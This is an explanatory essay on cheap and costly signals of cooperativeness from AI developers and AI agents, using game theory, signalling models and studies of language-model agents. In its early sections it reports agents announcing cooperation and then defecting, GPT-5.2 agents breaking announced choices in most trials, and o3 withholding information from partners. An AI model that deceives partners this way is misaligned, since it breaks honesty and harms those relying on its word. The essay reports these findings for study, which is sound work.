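# Cheap and costly signals of cooperativeness in AI developers and AI agents

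## What a signal of cooperativeness is and when it carries information

A signal of cooperativeness is anything observable about a person, company or machine that others can use to judge whether it will cooperate with them. Economists, biologists and philosophers have studied such signals for decades, mainly through game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In AI, the signals come from the companies that develop models and from agents, which are programs that run on those models and negotiate, trade or share work with other programs. Outsiders can see only what a company publishes and what an agent writes, so they have to guess at everything else.

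A developer might pledge to release no new model until outside testers have examined it, and an AI agent might write "I will cooperate" before a round of a joint task. How much should either statement change a reader's mind about its source? *From Apology to Action* (2026) reports an experiment in which language-model agents exchanged messages between rounds of a game. Similar messages preceded different behavior in two of the trials. In one, Google's Gemini announced that it would pick the cooperative option in the next round, and both agents then cooperated. In the other, Anthropic's Claude proposed that both agents coordinate on the cooperative option, then defected while its opponent cooperated.

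The developer's pledge has the same problem over a longer period. A company that intends to wait for the testers would publish such a pledge, but so might a company that intends to wait only as long as waiting has no downside.

### Senders, receivers and types

Game theorists call the party that gives off a signal the sender, and the party that reads it and then acts the receiver. The receiver wants to work out the sender's type, a fact about the sender that affects its conduct but that the receiver cannot observe directly. Two types are enough for most purposes. A cooperator will cooperate when the receiver trusts it, and a defector will exploit the trust. A defector that sends the signal cooperators use is imitating them.

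Senders do not choose all their signals. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) counts as a signal any observable output that carries information about a company, a person or a product, including what a company leaves unsaid. Here, a pledge is a public statement of what the sender will or will not do. A label is a mark that gives others some fact about its bearer, such as which company made an AI agent. A group marker, or "tag" in the evolutionary literature, is a label or any other visible trait that shows that the sender belongs to a group. A group marker contains no promise, so the receiver has to infer that members of the group cooperate.

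Signals can also be cheap or costly. A defector can send a cheap signal as easily as a cooperator can, and faces no penalty if it proves false. With a costly signal, the sender loses something, either by sending it or if it proves false. The agent's "I will cooperate" is cheap talk, a message that the sender loses nothing by sending, that binds no one, and that no one can check at the time. The developer's pledge could be either type. It is costly if customers would leave after a breach or a court could enforce the promise, but as cheap as the agent's message if nobody could notice a breach.

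### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two games recur throughout the research on cooperation. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, use the same four payoffs for both, so that only the order differs:

| The player's choice and the partner's | Player's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Player's payoff, stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 5 |
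| Player defects, partner cooperates | 5 | 3 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns a higher payoff by defecting whatever the partner does (5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects). If both players defect for this reason, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. A player who expects the partner to cooperate does best by cooperating (5 instead of 3), and the only reason to defect is the fear that the partner will. If *p* is the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperation earns 5*p* on average and defection earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so cooperation is the better choice when *p* exceeds one third. A signal that raises *p* from below one third to above it therefore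 changes the receiver's best choice from defecting to cooperating.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no value of *p* has this effect on a receiver who cares only about its own points. By the same reasoning, a cooperator in that game must want something besides its own points. For example, an agent that values its partner's points at more than two thirds of its own will cooperate with anyone, because mutual cooperation is then worth more to it than 3 + (2/3 × 3) = 5, which is what it would get by cheating.

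The players may instead expect to meet again. Over ten rounds against a partner who opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's last move, a player who always cooperates earns 30 points and one who always defects earns 14. Against a partner who always defects, a player who cooperates once and then defects earns 9 points instead of 10. So with many rounds ahead and small stakes in each, the receiver can test the partner at the risk of losing one point, and hardly needs a signal. Signals matter most when the first mistake would cause a large loss or there is no second round.

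### Separating, pooling and the likelihood ratio

An equilibrium is an outcome in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour alone. In a separating equilibrium, cooperators and defectors send different signals, so the receiver can tell them apart. This can happen when the signal requires a sacrifice that cooperators will make and defectors will not. In a pooling equilibrium, both types send the same signal, so the receiver learns nothing about the sender's type. For example, if careful and careless developers all find it worthwhile to publish a page of safety principles, readers can't use the page's existence to tell which kind of developer wrote it.

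Most real signals lie somewhere between these poles, and the likelihood ratio measures where. It is the share of cooperators who send the signal divided by the share of defectors who send it. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives:

odds of a cooperator after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

If 90% of the cooperators and 30% of the defectors in a group of 100 each send a signal, the ratio of the two rates is 3. Of the 120 senders, 90 are cooperators, so seeing the signal raises the probability that the sender is a cooperator from 50% to 75%. If 95% of the cooperators and 90% of the defectors carry a label, the ratio is only about 1.06. Of the 185 who carry it, 95 are cooperators, or about 51%, so the receiver learns almost nothing from the label even though nearly every cooperator carries it.

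A missing label is more informative. Only 15 of the 200 lack it, but 10 of those are defectors, so its absence lowers the probability that the sender is a cooperator to one third. A safety pledge that nearly the whole industry has signed could work this way, and observers would learn far more from a refusal than from a signature. Rosenstock points out more generally that a signal's content depends as much on the messages senders did not send as on the ones they did.

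How much a shift in belief matters depends on the receiver's initial belief. A receiver in the stag hunt who thinks that 20% of partners cooperate should defect, because the threshold for cooperating is one third. The signal with a ratio of 3 raises that estimate to 43%, so the receiver should now cooperate, but the label raises it only to 21%, so the receiver should still defect.

A signal does not have to be true to carry information. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents played repeated games in which each agent planned privately, announced a choice publicly and then acted. In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal, the expensive one being the selfish choice. Groups of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke their announcements in 96.7% of trials and groups of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick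 in 98.4%, but in opposite directions. The GPT agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, while the Llama agents announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones. A receiver who knew both records would therefore have reason to treat an announcement of "expensive" as a sign that the agent will cooperate.

That reading would not carry over to other games. Across the study's six games, Llama broke between 10.2% and 98.6% of its announcements, depending on the game, and Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 61.9% in another. A signal's likelihood ratio therefore depends on both the population of senders and the situation. An agent's good record in one kind of task is weak evidence of how reliable its announcements are in a different kind.

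### Beneficence signaling

Rosenstock applies this way of thinking to AI companies, using the term "beneficence signaling" for the ways developers express to one another, users, regulators and the public that their technology and their way of building it lead to good outcomes for society. Examples include ethics principles, agreements to independent audits, scores on fairness tests and press releases about reducing harm. According to Rosenstock, a statement of ethical commitment signals ethical intent only if it actually correlates with ethical behaviour among the actors who issue such statements. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a pledge signals cooperativeness to the extent that cooperators make it more often than defectors do, so strong wording helps only if it deters some defectors from signing.

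The people who draft a company's principles may mean every word, but the document can still be useless as a guide to what the company will do if nothing inside the company or in its market ties its conduct to the text. On Rosenstock's account, a receiver also can't tell sincere signatories from opportunists by their intentions, which no one can detect.

AI agents look like a partial exception, because researchers can make them write down their plans. In the conditions where agents broke the most announcements, Shi and colleagues found that the private plan already included the breach in more than 90% of cases. They also warn that a model generates such a plan like any other text, and that the plan may not reflect the computation behind the choice. Outside the laboratory, a receiver would not normally see the plan.

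Signals can also become less informative over time. Rosenstock invokes Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose customers start to reward the signal that 90% of cooperators and 30% of defectors send. More defectors then have a reason to send it. If a sender is initially as likely to be a cooperator as a defector, the signal raises the probability of a cooperator to only 60% once 60% of defectors send it, and leaves it at 50% once 90% do. Student essays lost value as a signal in the same way. Teachers could take an essay as evidence of learning until ChatGPT let students produce one without the learning.

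A signal can still be informative when some people use it dishonestly. A shopper who finds 2 kg of rice in a bag marked 5 kg blames the vendor and goes on trusting kilograms. Sellers can keep up small deceptions more easily with vaguer units, such as the bushel, because nobody can say exactly when they have cheated. A promise to develop AI "responsibly" is vague in the same way, so it is hard to say exactly when a developer has broken it.

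The framework includes no measurements, and for developers they will be hard to get. Estimating a likelihood ratio requires data on the later conduct of many senders. Shi and colleagues had about 126,000 agent-rounds to draw on, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. Any ratio for these companies' pledges therefore rests on very few cases and a good deal of judgment.

### Willingness and ability

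A sender can want to cooperate but be bad at it, so *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats AI agents' cooperative capabilities separately from their cooperative dispositions. Rosenstock adopts an account of trustworthiness with the same two parts: competence in the matter at hand, and a readiness to treat the other party's reliance as a compelling reason to act.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) measures cooperation and competence separately. Ten agents, all running the same model, each held information that the others needed for their tasks. Sharing was free, and the experimenters instructed every agent to maximise the group's revenue. In the cooperation test, software issued all the requests and the agents only had to answer them, so a shortfall in output pointed to withholding. In the competence test, software answered every request, so a shortfall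 pointed to incompetence. OpenAI's o3 reached 15.2% of the attainable output in the cooperation test and 94.9% in the competence test. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 86.4% and 25.6%.

In ordinary play both models did badly, at 16.9% and 30.5% of the attainable output, and a partner who saw only those totals could not have known that o3 was withholding information while Gemini was doing its tasks badly. The difference matters in practice because a small payment for sharing improved the models that withheld information, while step-by-step instructions improved the ones that lacked competence.

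Even an honest message may come from an agent that has misunderstood the game. *From Apology to Action* records a trial in which Claude described mutual defection as cooperation. A developer's pledge has the same weakness when the developer does not know how to keep it. A company may sincerely promise that its model will never assist a certain kind of attack but have no reliable way to stop it from doing so, so the company's sincerity is of limited use to people relying on the promise.

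### Present character and later conduct

A signal may be accurate when the sender gives it but out of date by the time the receiver relies on it. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) compare two agents that currently behave the same way. Both cooperate with copies of themselves, but one does so because it cares about the group for its own sake, and the other because the copies share its goals. If a copy is given a reward opposed to the agent's own, only the agent that cares about the group should keep cooperating. A receiver therefore cannot tell which kind of agent it is dealing with from a long record of cooperation under shared goals.

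The change may come much sooner with current AI agents. In their experiments, Perrault and Wilder did not find very stable dispositions of this sort. Framing the task differently or suggesting a different role could change a model's behaviour dramatically. Developers can also copy an agent or train it further, so the agent that acts on an announcement may differ from the one that made it in ways the receiver never sees.

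Pledges are about later conduct, often under incentives that neither side can foresee. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines an extreme case: how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not trample them if AI one day gave it a decisive strategic advantage. The paper calls a commitment credible when adversaries believe that the party making it will uphold it. The United States could try to convince adversaries that it would not want to trample anyone, or it could change its own future choices so that trampling would bring it no benefit or would no longer be possible. An adversary who accepts everything the United States conveys about its present wishes can still worry about the next government's, and only changing the available choices would do much to address that worry.

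## Theory of costly signals: when imitation does not pay

A defector will copy the cooperators' signal whenever the benefit of copying exceeds its cost. The theory of costly signals describes when the cost is too high for copying to be worthwhile. It began with a problem in hiring, where an employer can see how much education an applicant has but not how productive the applicant will be. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked when the employer could use education to infer productivity.

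### Spence's separating condition

In Spence's example, workers in one group are each worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are each worth 2. Education adds nothing to their output, but it takes money, time and effort. A level of education *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a required level *k* and 1 to everyone else, so workers have no reason to choose any level except 0 or *k*. The less productive workers choose 0 if 1 > 2 − *k*, which means *k* > 1. The more productive workers choose *k* if 2 − *k*/2 > 1, which means *k* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, and the employer finds that each new hire is worth what they are paid.

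The same two inequalities apply to cooperators and defectors. A signal separates them if

cooperator's gain from being believed > cooperator's cost of signalling, and

defector's gain from being believed < defector's cost of signalling.

Suppose that being believed to be a cooperator is worth 10 to either type of AI developer, perhaps because a large customer will then sign a contract. An outside audit costs a cooperator 4 and a defector 14. The cooperator would gain 6 overall by commissioning the audit and the defector would lose 4, so only the cooperator commissions one. The difference in cost could come from what the auditors find. If both developers pay a fee of 4, and the defector also faces a 50% risk that the auditors expose something that costs it 20, its expected cost is 4 + (0.5 × 20) = 14. If the auditors caught only a quarter of defectors, that cost would fall to 9, and defectors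 would commission audits too.

A donation to charity has no such built-in difference. Both types donate at a price of 8, neither does at 12, and there is no price at which only one type donates.

The defector's potential gain matters as much as the price. If a defector could make 15 by exploiting the customer's trust, it would still be 1 ahead after paying 14 for an audit, so the audit would no longer separate the types. Asking for a bigger donation would make matters worse. Cooperators would give no more than 10, which is still what being believed is worth to them, but defectors would give up to 15, so a donation of 12 would reliably identify a defector.

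A signal with the same price for everyone can also favour cooperators, if they gain more from sending it. *Can costly signals fix hiring*, a research summary from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a paid "boost" for job seekers. Unqualified workers who buy it still have to compete with better candidates at the interview, so the boost is worth less to them at the same price. Similarly, a developer whose customers will discover within a month that it is only imitating cooperation gains less from their trust than one that expects to keep its customers for ten years.

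A signal that works can still be wasteful. If the two groups in Spence's example are the same size and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive ones get 2 minus an education cost of more than 0.5, which also leaves them with less than 1.5. Everyone would be better off without the signal, but no productive worker gains by giving it up alone. Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 gives the employer no new information and cuts the productive group's net pay from 1.45 to 1.05. An industry could end up with needlessly expensive audits in the same way, although audits at least find some faults that developers can repair, whereas education in the example is assumed not to raise productivity.

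### The handicap principle and its critics

Biologists met the same problem in animals. A peacock's train looks like a burden, yet peahens appear to prefer males that carry one. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace the usual explanation to the biologist Amotz Zahavi, who proposed in 1975 that such "handicaps" work as a test, because a male who survives in spite of one shows females his quality. He later extended the idea, claiming that all signals must be costly to be reliable. The claim was controversial for years, partly because it did not explain how a cost would enforce honesty.

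*Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990) models mathematically how males advertise their quality to females. Each male has a quality *q* that females can't see. He chooses a level of advertising *a*, from which females infer a perceived quality *p*. His fitness falls with *a* and rises with *p*. The crucial assumption is that better males lose less fitness from a small increase in *a*, relative to what they gain from a small increase in *p*. Grafen proved that a stable outcome then exists in which better males advertise more and females judge them correctly. Conversely, he proved that in any stable outcome where advertising rises with quality, the signal must be honest, costly, and costlier for worse males.

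In Grafen's worked example, a male of quality *q* who advertises at level *a* survives with probability *q* to the power *a*, where *a* is at least 1. Raising *a* from 1 to 2 lowers survival from 80% to 64% for a male of quality 0.8, and from 20% to 4% for a male of quality 0.2. If a survivor's number of mates is proportional to the cube of his perceived quality, and the worst males have a quality of 0.2, Grafen's formulas give the 0.8 male an advertising level of about 6.9, which cuts his survival to about 21%. A male of quality 0.2 who advertised as much would have 64 times as many mates if he survived, but his chance of surviving would be about 1 in 70,000.

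The 21% looks like the price of honesty, but the 1 in 70,000 is what stops the weak male from cheating. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, show that the two can come apart completely. In their model, a sender asks for an amount *z* of some resource, as a chick begs for food, and gets a benefit *B*(*z*) from it. The receiver wants to give *ẑ*, the amount that suits the sender's true condition, and the sender would like more. Some further effect of signalling, *T*, has to make *ẑ* the sender's best request. Where benefits and costs simply add up, the general form of *T* near *ẑ* is

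*T*(*z*) = *D* − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

Here *B*′ and *B*″ are the first and second derivatives of the benefit, and *ε* is any positive number. When *T* is added to *B*, most of the terms cancel, and the sender's fitness near *ẑ* is approximately

*B*(*ẑ*) + *D* − *ε*(*z* − *ẑ*)².

This is highest when the sender asks for exactly *ẑ*, and exaggeration lowers it. *D* is the effect of signalling on an honest sender. It moves the curve up or down without moving the peak, so it can be a loss, zero or a benefit. When survival and reproduction multiply instead of adding up, the terms are no longer independent, but honest signals can still be free or beneficial.

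Suppose the audit finds faults whose repair saves the cooperator 6. The audit then leaves the cooperator 2 better off before any customer hears of it, and it still separates the types as long as it costs a defector 14. An audit that cost both types 9 would be expensive but would not separate them. The amount a developer spends on a signal is therefore a poor measure of the signal's reliability. The receiver needs to estimate what the same signal would have cost a defector.

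Grafen's model accounts for this difference, since it depends on worse males facing higher costs. The dispute is about his conclusion that any signal of quality must be a handicap. Számadó and colleagues trace that conclusion to two extra assumptions: that cost always rises with the strength of the signal, and that the lowest-quality senders send no signal and incur no cost. Together, these assumptions rule out cost-free signals from the start. Penn and Számadó add that Grafen's males advertise only as much as benefits them, which is efficient investment rather than the waste Zahavi had in mind.

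The animal evidence also counts against Zahavi's account. Számadó and colleagues cite findings that the peacock's train does not hinder movement and that males with longer trains take off faster. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* tested the rival accounts against each other in an experiment with human participants and found that such trade-offs keep signals honest.

### Signals that some defectors copy

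Models of honest signalling do not establish whether a population will ever reach the honest outcome, and Számadó and colleagues note that it may settle into a partly dishonest one instead. This can happen when a signal's cost to defectors is above zero but too low to stop them from sending it.

Suppose 30 of 100 senders are cooperators, and receivers gain 1 by trusting a cooperator and lose 1 by trusting a defector. Receivers should then trust a sender only if the sender is at least as likely to be a cooperator as a defector. Being believed is again worth 10 to each sender, and the signal costs a cooperator 1 and a defector 5. If everyone sends the signal, only 30% of signals come from cooperators, so receivers start to ignore it. Once receivers act on it less than half the time, a defector's expected gain from sending it falls below 5, and defectors stop. But then only cooperators send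 the signal, so receivers should trust it again, which gives defectors a reason to resume sending it.

These pressures balance when 30 of the 70 defectors send the signal and receivers act on it half the time. Half of the signals then come from cooperators, so receivers do equally well by trusting the signal or ignoring it. A defector that imitates expects (0.5 × 10) − 5 = 0, the same as one that stays silent. Cooperators expect (0.5 × 10) − 1 = 4, so all of them send the signal. Game theorists call this a hybrid equilibrium because it lies between separating and pooling. The signal has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which raises the probability that the sender is a cooperator from 30% to 50%.

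If the defectors' cost rises from 5 to 8 in this model, defectors still imitate until half the signals are false, but receivers now act on the signal 80% of the time, and a cooperator's expected gain rises from 4 to 7. Imitation stops only when the cost exceeds 10. Finding some defectors among the signatories of a pledge therefore does not show that the pledge is worthless or that its cost has no effect.

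### Cost and difficulty of faking

A defector may also fail to imitate a signal because it can't produce a convincing copy. Rosenstock separates this "fakeability" from cost, asking how hard it is to send a signal successfully without doing what the signal is meant to indicate. Rosenstock also cites earlier work with O'Connor on how signals of cooperative intent can stabilise risky cooperation and help cooperative strategies survive among competitors. For apologies, a small calculation shows how cost and difficulty of faking can substitute for each other.

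Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 5 for cheating a cooperator). Cooperators sometimes defect by mistake, so they forgive a partner who apologises. A faker defects in every round and apologises every time. Let *c* be the cost of an apology and *d* the probability that the partner recognises a fake one and defects in the next round. The faker then earns on average

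5(1 − *d*) + *d* − *c* = 5 − 4*d* − *c*

per round. Leaving aside mistakes, cooperators earn 3, so faking does worse than cooperating when *c* + 4*d* is greater than 2. If partners never recognise a fake, an apology has to cost more than 2. A free apology does the same job if they recognise more than half the fakes, and at a cost of 1 they need to recognise only a quarter.

Each apology reduces the payoff of whoever makes it by the same amount, but over ten rounds a faker apologizes ten times and a cooperator who makes one mistake apologizes once. The apology must also be worthwhile for the cooperator. Each later round of mutual cooperation yields 2 more than a round of mutual defection, so an apology that reduces the cooperator's payoff by 3 is worthwhile if it restores cooperation for at least two rounds. Costly apologies therefore suit long relationships, and a cooperator near the end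 of a short one may not apologize.

### Four ways of paying

The timing of a signal's cost also matters, as does whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Political scientists who study how states make threats credible long worked with two mechanisms that James Fearon set out in 1997. A state sinks costs when it spends something it can't recover whatever it does next. It ties its hands when it arranges to lose something later if it backs down. Quek observed in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) that these differ both in timing and in whether the cost depends on conduct, which leaves two other combinations. Installment costs fall due in the future whatever the sender does. The sender incurs reducible costs at once but can recover some or all of them by doing what it said it would do.

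*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the four mechanisms to AI and includes a case study of language-model releases. The table combines some of its examples with a calculation. In the calculation, a developer that has won a customer's trust earns 10 by keeping its promise and 15 by breaking it, and each signal costs 8. Under reducible costs, the developer gets all 8 back if it keeps the promise.

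| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Payoff for keeping the promise | Payoff for breaking it | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | Never | 10 | 15 | |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | 2 | 7 | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | 2 | 7 | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | 10 | 7 | Public commitments to test models |
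| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | 10 | 7 | Investments in more interpretable models |

After a sunk or installment cost, breaking the promise still earns 5 more than keeping it. These costs can reveal something about the sender's type, but they don't deter a defector once the receiver trusts it. Tied hands and reducible costs make it profitable even for a defector to keep the promise. The receiver then hardly needs to know the sender's type, as long as the penalty will actually follow a breach or the refund depends on good conduct.

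CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender bears a cost if it backs down. That definition covers tied hands and reducible costs, but not sunk and installment costs, which the sender bears either way. CSET also counts licensing and registration requirements among the sunk costs. But if the law requires every developer to register, defectors will register too, and registration won't distinguish them from cooperative developers, however much it costs.

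Real signals usually combine several mechanisms. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year, is an installment cost. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy evacuated the families of personnel at the Guantánamo base. The evacuation had an immediate cost but would have reduced losses in a war, so it was a reducible cost that supported a threat to fight. A sender that promises restraint instead needs a cost that it recovers by holding back.

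A sender may stop paying installment costs. For example, a developer that announces an annual budget for outside testing can cut it in the third year. Quek therefore suggests that a signal of this kind may need tied hands to support it. Reducible costs look more promising. In Quek's survey experiments, they were the only kind that made a threat more credible even when low.

### Foreclosure guarantees

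*Demonstrating Restraint* examines a case in which the defector's gain could exceed the cost of any ordinary signal, since a decisive strategic advantage would let the United States get its way in every field indefinitely. Whether aggressive or restrained, the United States would want to keep frightened adversaries from attacking before it had that advantage. But an aggressive United States would gain more from avoiding an attack, because it would then have a chance to dominate everyone else. It would therefore bear any sunk or installment cost that a restrained one would, just as the defector who could gain 15 kept donating after the cooperators had dropped out.

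Tying hands would work only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeded the gains from domination. The usual penalty is a loss of reputation, but American voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and a country able to dominate others may no longer need their goodwill. A penalty that looks severe today could also look small later. Enormous economic growth from AI, for instance, might make sums that now seem very large trivial. The United States could instead place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise. This reducible cost would not depend on anyone's outrage, but the assets would still have to be worth more than the gains from domination.

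*Demonstrating Restraint* therefore also considers foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to trample its adversaries later. These guarantees remove the column for breaking the promise from the table above. The United States might guarantee that its AI systems lack certain capabilities, such as designing "wonder weapons" or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might guarantee that the systems would refuse to use those capabilities, even if an operator ordered them to.

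Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. Adversaries would also have to check the systems they knew about and rule out secret ones, perhaps by tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. An AI system without any obvious military capability could still make discoveries that people turned into weapons. And because AI systems help to build their successors, each generation would have to pass the restriction on to the next. A restriction that nobody could remove would also be dangerous, because people might later need to correct a faulty system's goals, and someone could use the same technique to lock in bad principles.

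Reassurance requires less if adversaries doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would abuse one. It then only has to keep their fear below the point at which they would attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that several imperfect measures together might achieve this.

### Costs that reveal wealth

In Grafen's model, females want to know a male's quality, and they can infer it from his handicap because high-quality males bear it more easily. Someone judging whether an AI developer will cooperate needs to know its intentions, and a strong developer may have bad ones. Spence similarly notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs but not for others, because its cost may be linked to one kind of ability and not to another.

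Suppose a rich developer feels the loss of each unit of money half as much as a poor one does. The donation of 12 then feels like 6 to a rich developer, which is less than the 10 it gains from being believed. Rich cooperators and rich defectors both donate, and poor developers of both types do not, so the donation reveals who is rich. Its likelihood ratio for cooperation is 1, unless cooperators are more or less common among the rich than among the poor. A customer who insisted on the donation would also turn away every poor cooperator. Rosenstock adds that an expensive signal may be incompatible with competitive success, in which case some developers that would like to send it can't afford to.

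A signal is evidence of intent only if it makes exploitation itself costly. A company that agrees to a fine for breaking a promise pays nothing if it keeps its word. The fine deters a company that would otherwise cheat only if it exceeds what the company would gain by cheating, so a fixed fine that restrains a small company may have no effect on a large one with more to gain.

### Effort that AI makes cheap

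Many everyday signals are costly only in effort. A job application that shows real knowledge of the employer's work takes hours to write, and few people spend hours on a job they don't want. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* draws on Spence to argue that such signals were credible because candidates differed in how easily they could supply the knowledge and effort required, and that generative AI makes the signals much easier to produce. Suppose a tailored letter used to take a keen applicant 4 units of effort and an indifferent one 14, and a language model reduces both to 1. If being believed is worth 10 units to each of them, only the keen applicant would have sent the letter before, but now both will, so it no longer shows the employer who is keen.

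A fall in cost undermines a signal when the cost to the wrong type drops below what that type gains by sending it. If the model had lowered the two costs to 1 and 11, the letter would work as well as before and waste less of the keen applicant's time. A model could even make a signal more informative by removing a cost difference unrelated to what the receiver wants to know, such as the extra effort an able applicant needs to write in a second language.

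AI developers used to send signals of this kind as well. A detailed reply to a critic or a long and careful safety report was some evidence that people inside the company had spent time on the problem. A language model can now draft either in minutes. An AI agent's messages never took that kind of time to write.

Free labels can lose their meaning even without AI. MIT IDE reports that 88.6% of workers on gig-work platforms eventually marked themselves as available for 30 or more hours a week, however busy they were. A receiver can respond by charging for the signal. A fee would discourage some of these workers, but it would also favour those who could easily afford it. The receiver can instead ask for something that exposes a defector to more risk than a cooperator, as the audit did. Better writing does not reduce that risk, unless the auditors rely on documents that the developer's own models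 wrote.

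## Theory of cheap talk: when a costless pledge can be believed

A developer can publish a pledge for almost nothing, and an agent can announce its intentions for free. Such messages can still carry information to the extent that the speaker and listener want the same thing, because the listener acts on them, and a misinformed listener may do something that hurts the speaker as well. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two views common among economists, that nobody has a reason to tell the truth when talk is free and that people who can talk will find their way to a good outcome.

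### Promises in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma

In Farrell and Rabin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, Susan and Roberto each choose how hard to work on a joint project. They get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, the one who does gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan promises to work hard and asks Roberto to do the same. Even if he believes her, he gets 8 by slacking and only 7 by working hard. Susan gains 2 from his effort whether or not she works hard, so she would make the same promise either way.

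The promise is no more credible if some senders are cooperators who would keep it out of concern for their partner. Defectors lose nothing by making it too, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The ratio rises above 1 only if some defectors dislike lying. Farrell and Rabin accept that people lie less than game theory predicts, but assume a speaker who tells the truth only when doing so benefits the speaker. For an AI developer under commercial pressure, this is a cautious assumption, not a description of how the developer behaves.

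### Babbling

Costless messages are credible when nobody has a reason to lie. Suppose a firm wants to give a demanding job to an able applicant and an easy job to a less able one, and each applicant also wants the job that suits her ability. An applicant can then say how able she is, and the firm can believe her.

Even here, there is a second equilibrium. If the firm ignores what applicants say, they may as well say anything. And if their words are unrelated to their ability, the firm is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every game with cheap talk has one. Farrell and Rabin think the babbling equilibrium is absurd in this example, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But if the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor performance,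 both kinds of applicant will say they are able, so the firm has a good reason to ignore them.

A public that ignores every AI safety pledge could be in either of two situations. If careless developers sign as readily as careful ones, ignoring the pledges is sensible, and only a change in incentives would make them informative. But if developers would have little reason to mislead a public that took pledges seriously, the public's current indifference may be all that stops them from writing meaningful pledges.

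A sender may also prefer to say nothing. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a worker knows which of two tasks a firm should undertake. She gets 2 if the firm hires her for the right task and 1 if it hires her for the wrong one, but 3 if it doesn't know which is right and hires her as a manager to choose. So she keeps quiet, even though she has no wish to deceive the firm. A developer could similarly gain more by leaving a regulator unsure of its plans than by announcing any of them.

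### Partly shared interests

Most relationships fall between full agreement and outright conflict. The standard model of this middle ground, usually called the Crawford–Sobel model, comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender knows some quantity, the receiver does not, and the receiver takes an action that affects both. They found that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true one. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.)

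Suppose the true safety of a developer's model is *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A customer chooses how far to rely on the model, *a*, and wants *a* to equal *t*. The developer wants the customer to rely on it a little more, at *t* + *b*, where *b* is the developer's bias. The customer's loss is (*a* − *t*)² and the developer's is (*a* − *t* − *b*)².

An exact report can't be believed. If the customer took the developer's figure at face value, the developer would add *b* to it. If the customer subtracted something, the developer would add that too. A coarse report, which gives only an interval, can be believed, because even the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to tempt the developer. The customer responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval. At the boundary between two intervals, the developer must be indifferent between the two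 messages, so its ideal response, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between their midpoints. This makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it.

With *b* = 0.05, three intervals fit, with lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 and cutoffs near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth would not fit, because even if the first had no length, the others would need 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, more than the available 1. A developer whose model is at 0.10 wants the customer to choose 0.15. The honest message leads the customer to choose about 0.07, and the next one up leads to 0.30, which is further from 0.15, so the developer tells the truth.

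Even two intervals require 4*b* to be less than 1, so only babbling remains once the bias reaches 1/4. For several levels of bias, the table gives the largest possible number of distinct messages and the customer's typical (root-mean-square) error when the developer uses that many.

| Developer's bias *b* | Distinct messages | Customer's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
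| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.29 |

The intervals also get longer towards the top of the scale. At a bias of 0.05, the most flattering message covers more than half of all models, and the least flattering covers about an eighth. An admission of weakness from a developer that wants to look safe is therefore more precise than a claim of excellence.

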